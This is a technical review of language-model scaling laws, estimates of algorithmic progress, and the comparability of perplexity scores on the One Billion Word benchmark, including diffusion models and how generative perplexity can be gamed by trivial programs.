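Doubling the amount of training text lowered cross-entropy by about 4.4%. The best model size grew more slowly, roughly as the 0.69th power of the amount of text. For models that predict characters, cross-entropy fell faster as the text grew, with an exponent of about −0.094.

Because the curve is so shallow, a small improvement in the model lowers cross-entropy as much as a large increase in training text. LSTMs with four layers did about 1.5% worse than those with two, and it would take about 25% more text to make up the difference. If the same slope held for the full vocabulary and all the record models, the 27% fall in cross-entropy between 2013 and 2019 would be equivalent to training on over 100 times as much text. This is only an illustration, because the experiments covered neither n-gram models nor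 transformers. This kind of power law also leaves out the lower limit on cross-entropy that real language has.

Hestness and colleagues found nearly the same exponent for LSTMs and for recurrent highway networks, which process each word in several steps. They concluded that a better architecture shifts the curve down without making it steeper. If so, an innovation would have the same effect as multiplying the training text by a fixed factor, whatever the scale. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) suggests that the exponent may stay the same because it depends only on the language. The theory predicts the exponent from how quickly additional context makes the next token more predictable and how quickly the correlation between tokens fades with distance. The prediction matched learning curves on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

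### The best-known estimate

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the training compute needed to reach a given score halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023 (95% confidence interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months). The estimate is based on about 230 results on WikiText-103, WikiText-2 and the Penn Treebank, not on the One Billion Word benchmark. The Penn Treebank is a much smaller collection of news text.

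Their method starts from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's cross-entropy L from its number of parameters N and the size of its training text D. To this they added the year of publication Y:

L = (A / N^α) × exp(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B / D^β) × exp(−b(Y − Y₀))

The first term is the error from the model's limited size, and the second is the error from limited training text. Y₀ is a reference year, and the other constants are fitted. If a and b were zero, a model from 2023 would do no better than one from 2013 with the same size and training text. Positive values mean that the error falls each year even when size and training text stay the same.

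In the fitted formula, a/α is about 0.06 and b/β about 0.90, so effective model size grew by a factor of exp(0.06) a year and effective text by exp(0.90). Compute is proportional to the product of the two, so effective compute grew by a factor of exp(0.96), or 2.6, a year. That is a halving time of 8.7 months, close to the headline figure. The combined effect is clear, but neither a nor b differs significantly from zero by itself, so the fit doesn't establish whether progress reduced the need for parameters or for text.

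With an extra term for transformers, the fit gives the architecture a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2. The interval is wide, from 3.3 to 45.7.

Ho and colleagues also divided the improvement between pairs of models among different factors, averaging each factor's effect over the different orders in which the factors could be added. The pair closest to the later part of this benchmark's record is an LSTM from 2016 and Baevski and Auli's transformer. For that pair, they attribute 79% of the predicted improvement to larger model size and 21% to better algorithms. Across the whole period, they put the share of algorithms at 5 to 40%.

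Their estimate also implies that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%. At that rate, five years would lower perplexity on the One Billion Word benchmark from 67.6 to about 40. Measured in bits, that is a little under half of the record's fall. This is a rough guess, because the rate comes from other texts and mostly from neural networks, while the record starts with an n-gram model.

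The paper lists several weaknesses in the data. Results are sparse for the years before 2017, which make up most of the period in which the One Billion Word record fell. New algorithms and larger budgets often arrived together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Tokenisation is another problem, because the fit uses token-level perplexity. In one earlier experiment, switching an LSTM from words to word pieces lowered its perplexity by about 30%. Correcting for vocabulary size changed the halving time only slightly, to 8.0 months, possibly because most results on each benchmark used similar vocabularies.

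### Gains that grow with scale

The 7.2-fold estimate treats the transformer's advantage as nearly the same at every compute budget. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training LSTMs and transformers of several sizes on web text. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformers to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the curves for the two architectures to the budgets of 2017 gives a factor of about 77.

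Gundlach and colleagues compare this with a 60-fold gain that they attribute to Ho and colleagues. Ho and colleagues' own estimate is 7.2-fold, though they also cite an earlier result that found a 61-fold gain on translation.

Most other innovations had small effects that did not grow with scale. When the team removed four later improvements from a modern transformer, including its activation function and its way of marking word order, the slope of its scaling curve hardly changed. All the changes the team tested, including the switch from LSTMs, produced a combined gain of less than tenfold at small scale. Extrapolated to the computing budgets of 2023, the total gain is 3,360-fold, most of it from the transformer and a better balance between model size and training text. Ho and colleagues had estimated a gain of about 22,000-fold.

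These results conflict with the conclusion of Hestness and colleagues that architecture does not affect the slope, but that study compared only recurrent networks. The largest model in the newer experiments had 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2017 and 2023 are extrapolations, and they depend heavily on the exact slope for LSTMs. Researchers also know less about how to train LSTMs well at large scale, and better settings might narrow the gap.

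If the advantage does grow with scale, a benchmark of fixed size can only measure an innovation's benefit at that size. Shazeer and colleagues provide direct evidence from similar text. On the One Billion Word benchmark, their best low-budget mixture of experts had a perplexity 24% lower than a model that used the same amount of arithmetic. On 100 billion words of news, the difference was 39%. The ranking of older methods also changed. A small four-layer LSTM easily beat the Kneser-Ney model on the benchmark, with a perplexity of 46.0 against 67.6. On the larger corpus, the Kneser-Ney model was slightly ahead, at 45.3 against 47.0, though it was trained on 130 billion words and the LSTM on 100 billion.

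The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a mixture-of-experts transformer that always needs half the compute of an ordinary transformer. As compute budgets grow, its advantage over an LSTM rises by about 63% a year, while its advantage over the ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two. A trend measured from an old baseline can therefore look exponential even if no one has improved on the current method. The One Billion Word record starts from an even older baseline, an n-gram model.

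### Estimates since 2025

Recent estimates rely less on perplexity and more on what models can do. In December 2025, the research group Epoch AI published *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a study led by Ho that puts results from many benchmarks on one scale of capability and compares each model's position with its training compute. Epoch AI concludes that reaching the same capability takes about one-sixth as much training compute each year as it did the year before.

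Other methods give very different answers. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracked the least compute that any model from 2023 to 2025 had needed to reach each level of capability. It found that this minimum fell by a factor of 16 to 60 per year, counting improvements made after initial training. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post objected that the result depends on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, that used unusually large amounts of compute for their ability. When later models match them with ordinary amounts of compute, progress looks faster than it was among the most efficient models.

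AI companies still use perplexity internally. In November 2026 OpenAI published the trend in its models' pretraining loss, the cross-entropy after the initial training on text. A month later Kaplan (2026) published the corresponding curve for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Both articles consider loss as a basis for limits on how fast companies advance their models. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

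## Why did the record stop near 22, and are later figures comparable?

After 2019, researchers largely stopped competing for the lowest perplexity on the One Billion Word benchmark. No one has shown that the record of 21.8 is close to the lowest possible score. Lower figures published since then are hard to compare with it. A score of 20.25 from 2021 almost certainly averages over word pieces instead of words, and one of 17.00 from 2026 comes from a model that receives information about the sentence it has to predict.

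### How low could perplexity go?

People call a benchmark saturated when scores are close to the best any model could reach or when researchers have lost interest in improving them. Researchers lost interest in improving the One Billion Word record, but no one knows how close it is to the lowest possible perplexity.

Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, split a model's cross-entropy into two parts:

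cross-entropy = entropy of the text + error of the model

The entropy is the lower limit set by the text itself, so only the error can fall. *Language Models* (2023), an introduction to the subject, notes that the idea that some uncertainty always remains goes back at least to Claude Shannon in 1951. The record of 4.45 bits per word is the sum of the entropy and the error, and no one knows how large each is.

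The last results gave no sign that perplexity had stopped falling, since the larger Transformer-XL still beat the smaller one by 1.7 points. But the perplexity of a model trained only on the benchmark's 0.8 billion words may level off well above the limit set by the entropy of the text, because those words do not contain everything that would help predict the news.

Human perplexity on the benchmark is often cited as about 12, or 3.58 bits per word. If that were right, the record would have to fall another 0.86 bits to match people, about half as much as it fell between 2013 and 2019. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) reject this figure, which they trace to a 2017 paper by Shen and colleagues. People in the 2017 study rated sentences from 0 ("clearly inhuman") to 3 ("clearly human") rather than predicting words, and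 the team divided the number of top ratings by the number of bottom ratings. The team then fitted a curve relating this ratio to perplexity for several language models and extended it to estimate human perplexity. The best of the models was a small LSTM, so the human value lay far beyond the data.

Shlegeris and colleagues tested people's predictions directly, but used OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, instead of the benchmark. In one experiment, 60 participants made 18,530 guesses about the next token. They were right 29% of the time, while GPT-3, a large model OpenAI released in 2020, was right 56% of the time. A model with only 125 million parameters beat every participant. Seven people who each made over 500 guesses did no better than the average.

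Perplexity can't be calculated from accuracy, and nobody can state probabilities for 50,000 possible tokens. So in a second experiment, 54 participants saw two candidate tokens at a time and judged how likely each was to be the real one. The resulting estimate of human perplexity was worse than the perplexity of GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters. Part of the gap is probably because people are bad at stating probabilities. Still, the results suggest that models can reach lower perplexity than humans, so even a correct human score for the benchmark would not show how far perplexity could fall.

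### Why researchers moved on

In February 2019, a month after Transformer-XL set the record, OpenAI published GPT-2, a transformer trained on web pages. OpenAI evaluated it zero-shot, meaning without training it on each benchmark's own training set. The largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, beat the best published results on seven of eight language-modelling datasets. The exception was the One Billion Word benchmark, where its perplexity was 42.16, almost twice the record. *Auto-Regressive Masked Diffusion Models* (Karami and Ghodsi, 2026) lists 75.20 for the small version and 55.72 for the medium one.

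The GPT-2 paper gave two likely reasons for the model's weak result. The benchmark was the largest of the eight datasets, so models trained on it had more text similar to the test set to learn from. Its preparation was also among the most destructive, because shuffling the sentences removes all long-range structure. GPT-2 could use about a thousand tokens of context but had only single sentences to work with.

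The GPT-3 paper left out the benchmark because a large share of the benchmark's text was in GPT-3's training data. A model that has seen the test sentences can do well by remembering them. Any model trained on a large crawl of the web may have this problem. The results in the original record avoided it because every model was trained on the same text, but the largest models no longer were.

Ngo, Araújo and colleagues at the AI company Cohere argued in *No News is Good News* (2021) that the benchmark had also become outdated. They trained three transformers with 128 million parameters, each on 10 gigabytes of text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The text dated from 2013 for one model, 2016 for another and 2020 for the third. The later the training text, the higher the model's perplexity on the benchmark, whose news dates from 2011 or earlier.

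Ngo and colleagues attribute this to changes in the world and in how people write about it. Knowing about recent events worsens a model's score. The experiment cannot rule out other causes, because the mix of websites in Common Crawl may also have changed between those years. It also does not explain why the record stopped improving, because the models that set the records learned from the benchmark's own old news.

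Ngo and colleagues also object to the benchmark's content. A model scores well for matching the style of news, whether or not what it writes is true, and they worry that this helps people who want to produce fake news. The test set also contains hateful sentences. The original articles may have quoted these in order to criticise them, but no one can check because the sentences have been shuffled. Ngo and colleagues advise against building benchmarks from news of a fixed period and against treating this one as a measure of general language ability. They accept it only as a test of how well a model learns a fixed distribution when the training and test text come from the same source, which is what the record from 2013 to 2019 measured.

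### The 20.25 of 2021

*H-Transformer-1D* reported a perplexity of 20.25 with a 144-million-parameter model and presented it as a new record. The result was 1.55 points below that of a Transformer-XL with over five times as many parameters. The model computes the influence of nearby words exactly and averages distant words in groups, which reduces computation on long texts.

The paper does not name its tokenizer, but the parameter counts leave little doubt that the model predicted word pieces. A smaller version has 53 million parameters and represents each vocabulary entry with 512 numbers. At that length, the benchmark's 793,471 words would need 406 million parameters. Its six layers take up about 19 million, which leaves room for about 67,000 lists of 512 numbers, or about 33,000 each for input and output. The same calculation for the 144-million-parameter version, with lists of 1,024 numbers,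 gives almost the same result. Even the adaptive inputs of Baevski and Auli, which give rare words shorter lists, took 128 million parameters, too many for either version.

If the score is per token, the lead over Transformer-XL depends on how many tokens there are per word:

| Tokens per word | Word-level equivalent of 20.25 |
|---|---|
| 1.000 | 20.25 |
| 1.025 | 21.8 |
| 1.1 | 27.4 |
| 1.2 | 37.0 |

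The lead disappears if the text averages 1.025 tokens per word, or one extra token in every 40 words. The true ratio is probably higher, because a vocabulary of 33,000 or even 67,000 is too small to include most of the benchmark's distinct words. Baevski and Auli avoided this problem by converting the scores of their word-piece models to word level before comparing them with the others.

The paper's comparison with its own baseline is more useful. An ordinary transformer of the same size, trained with the same code, reached a perplexity of 24.8, and the new method improved on that by 0.29 bits per token.

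The figure for OmniNet, another transformer, may also not be comparable. *Representation-based Masked Diffusion Model* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists it at 21.5 in a table that does not give the unit. If the perplexity is per token, a ratio of only 1.005 tokens per word would cancel OmniNet's lead over Transformer-XL.

### Diffusion language models

Many recent results on the benchmark come from research on diffusion language models, including *BlockGen* (2026). The most common kind, masked diffusion, starts from a row of mask symbols and replaces them with tokens over several steps, often many at once. During training, the training program hides a random share of the tokens in a sentence, and the model predicts them from the visible tokens on both sides. Researchers hope that such models will generate text faster than models that produce one token at a time, and they use the benchmark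 to check how much less accurate the diffusion models are.

These are the scores that appear together in recent tables:

| Model | Year | Perplexity | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer-XL, base | 2019 | 23.5 | Word |
| Ordinary transformer | 2024 | 22.83 | Word piece |
| D3PM | 2021 | at most 82.34 | Word piece |
| SEDD | 2024 | at most 32.68 | Word piece |
| MDLM | 2024 | at most 31.78 | Word piece |
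| BD3-LM, blocks of four tokens | 2025 | at most 28.23 | Word piece |
| ARMD | 2026 | 22.36 | Word piece |

All but the last come from *Block Diffusion* (2025), which introduced BD3-LM. Karami and Ghodsi added ARMD in January 2026.

The ordinary transformer's score can't be compared directly with Transformer-XL's, because the first is perplexity per token and the second is perplexity per word. The ordinary transformer's 22.83 is the lower number, but at 1.1 tokens per word it would be about 31 per word. Transformer-XL is ahead if the text has more than about 1.01 tokens per word.

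Even after this conversion, the transformer's figure would not be comparable with the original ones, because the standard tokenizer in this research comes from a version of Google's BERT language model that converts all text to lower case. The model never has to predict capital letters, and "US" and "us" become the same word. The test text therefore contains less information than the original, and a model needs fewer bits to predict it.

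D3PM's perplexity may be on yet another scale. *Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Sahoo, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2024), which introduced MDLM, notes that D3PM used a vocabulary of only about 8,000 tokens, which usually means more tokens per word and a lower perplexity. D3PM may therefore be further behind than it looks.

### Why diffusion scores are upper bounds

An ordinary language model calculates a sentence's probability by multiplying its predictions for each token from left to right. A masked diffusion model can produce the same sentence in many orders, and the sentence's probability depends on all of them. Even a 20-token sentence has more than two quintillion possible orders, so researchers calculate a bound on the probability instead of the exact value.

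A model might give a hypothetical two-token sentence a probability of 1/64 if it fills in the left token first and 1/16 if it fills in the right token first. If it chooses each order half the time, the sentence's true probability under the model is the average, 5/128, which is 4.68 bits. The bound averages the bits for the two orders, 6 and 4, and gives 5. The perplexity per token is then 5.66 instead of the true 5.06. The bound is never too low, and it is exact only if all orders give the same probability.

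For longer sentences, researchers estimate the bound from random samples:

bound = average over t of (1/t) × (sum of −ln p over the hidden tokens)

Here t is the share of tokens that the program hides, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and p is the model's probability for each hidden token. Dividing by t corrects for counting fewer tokens when t is small. The result depends on the samples, so repeated tests differ slightly. *DUEL* (2026) proposes exact likelihoods as an alternative and also covers this corpus, with the BERT tokenizer.

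The bound explains only part of the gap between diffusion models and ordinary ones. BD3-LM generates text in blocks from left to right and uses diffusion inside each block, so smaller blocks make it more like an ordinary model. Its perplexity fell from 30.60 with 16-token blocks to 29.83 with eight-token blocks and 28.23 with four-token blocks. With one-token blocks the bound is exact, but the model scored 25.56 after a short training run, while an ordinary transformer scored 22.88. *Block Diffusion* attributes this difference to noise in training. The training program hid only half the tokens on average, so the model learned from half as many predictions per step. When the program hid every token, the score fell to 22.88, matching the ordinary transformer's.

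For the first 100,000 training steps on this corpus, ARMD predicts only from left to right. Training then gradually shuffles the order of a few tokens, up to eight by step 300,000, and the model still works mostly from left to right. Its perplexity is 22.36, against 22.83 for the ordinary transformer, a difference of only 0.03 bits per token.

### One model with four scores

Comparisons are difficult even among diffusion models. Different papers report perplexities of 31.78, 27.04, 25.49 and 23.00 for MDLM. Some of the differences come from training length. Gupta, Satwik and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Masked Diffusion Language Models*, list 27.04 after 33 billion tokens and 25.49 after 65 billion. The 23.00 comes from a run of 10 million steps, ten times the usual number.

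Training length cannot explain the 31.78, because *Block Diffusion* also lists that figure for 65 billion tokens. The likely cause is how each team fitted short sentences into sequences of 128 tokens. *Partition Generative Modeling* (2025) filled the unused positions with padding and got 27.67 when it retrained MDLM, close to the original 27.04. Joining several sentences to fill the sequence leaves no padding. Padding is very easy to predict, so it lowers the average if the score includes it. Even if the score excludes it, the model may be able to infer the sentence's length from visible padding.

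The two newest results, from autumn 2026, need similar care. Gupta and colleagues reached 22.88 with a model that tends to fill in the rarer words of a sentence first, because these help most in predicting the rest. ADLM, the best earlier diffusion model in their comparison, had scored 24.46 after the same amount of training. The new score is a bound per lower-cased word piece, so it is not comparable with the 21.8.

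Hu and colleagues report 17.00, far below every other score here. Their model fills in the hidden tokens using a list of numbers that represents the whole sentence. These numbers are random when the model generates new text. But the reported perplexity comes from the training formula, in which another neural network computes the numbers from the sentence that the model has to predict. If they held the complete sentence, the perplexity would be 1. A fair score would add the bits needed to specify the numbers, but the formula leaves those bits out. Hu and colleagues suspect that padding explains part of the result, because the numbers can show where the padding begins.

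### Generative perplexity

Many papers on diffusion models also report generative perplexity, which measures how well a fixed language model, usually GPT-2 Large, predicts text generated by the model under test. It does not measure how well the model under test predicts text written by people.

This makes generative perplexity easy to game. The entropy in the formula at the start of this section is fixed by the test text, but here it is the entropy of the model's own output, which a model can lower by writing less varied text. Franca and Tong show that a model gets the best possible score by always writing the single text that the scorer rates most likely.

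They also built simple programs that achieve low generative perplexity without any training. One repeats the 64 most common tokens of the corpus in order of frequency, beginning with "the", a comma and a full stop. It scored 29.4 on this benchmark, while real sentences from the corpus scored 56.9 and the best trained diffusion model scored 72.1.

Researchers often report the variety of tokens within each text as a safeguard. The program also passes this test, because its text contains 64 different tokens, even though it writes the same text every time. Its variety was 4.16, compared with 4.33 for real sentences and 4.19 for the trained model with the best generative perplexity. The program did badly on measures that compare whole collections of generated and real text. These measures also ranked the trained models differently from generative perplexity. RDLM had by far the worst generative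 perplexity, 319.9, but came third of the nine trained entries when Franca and Tong averaged its ranks on six such measures.

Large improvements in generative perplexity can make little difference to a reader. Gupta and colleagues' model scored 83.35, compared with 177.94 for MDLM. But when a language model compared pairs of texts without knowing their source, it preferred the new model's text only 56% of the time.
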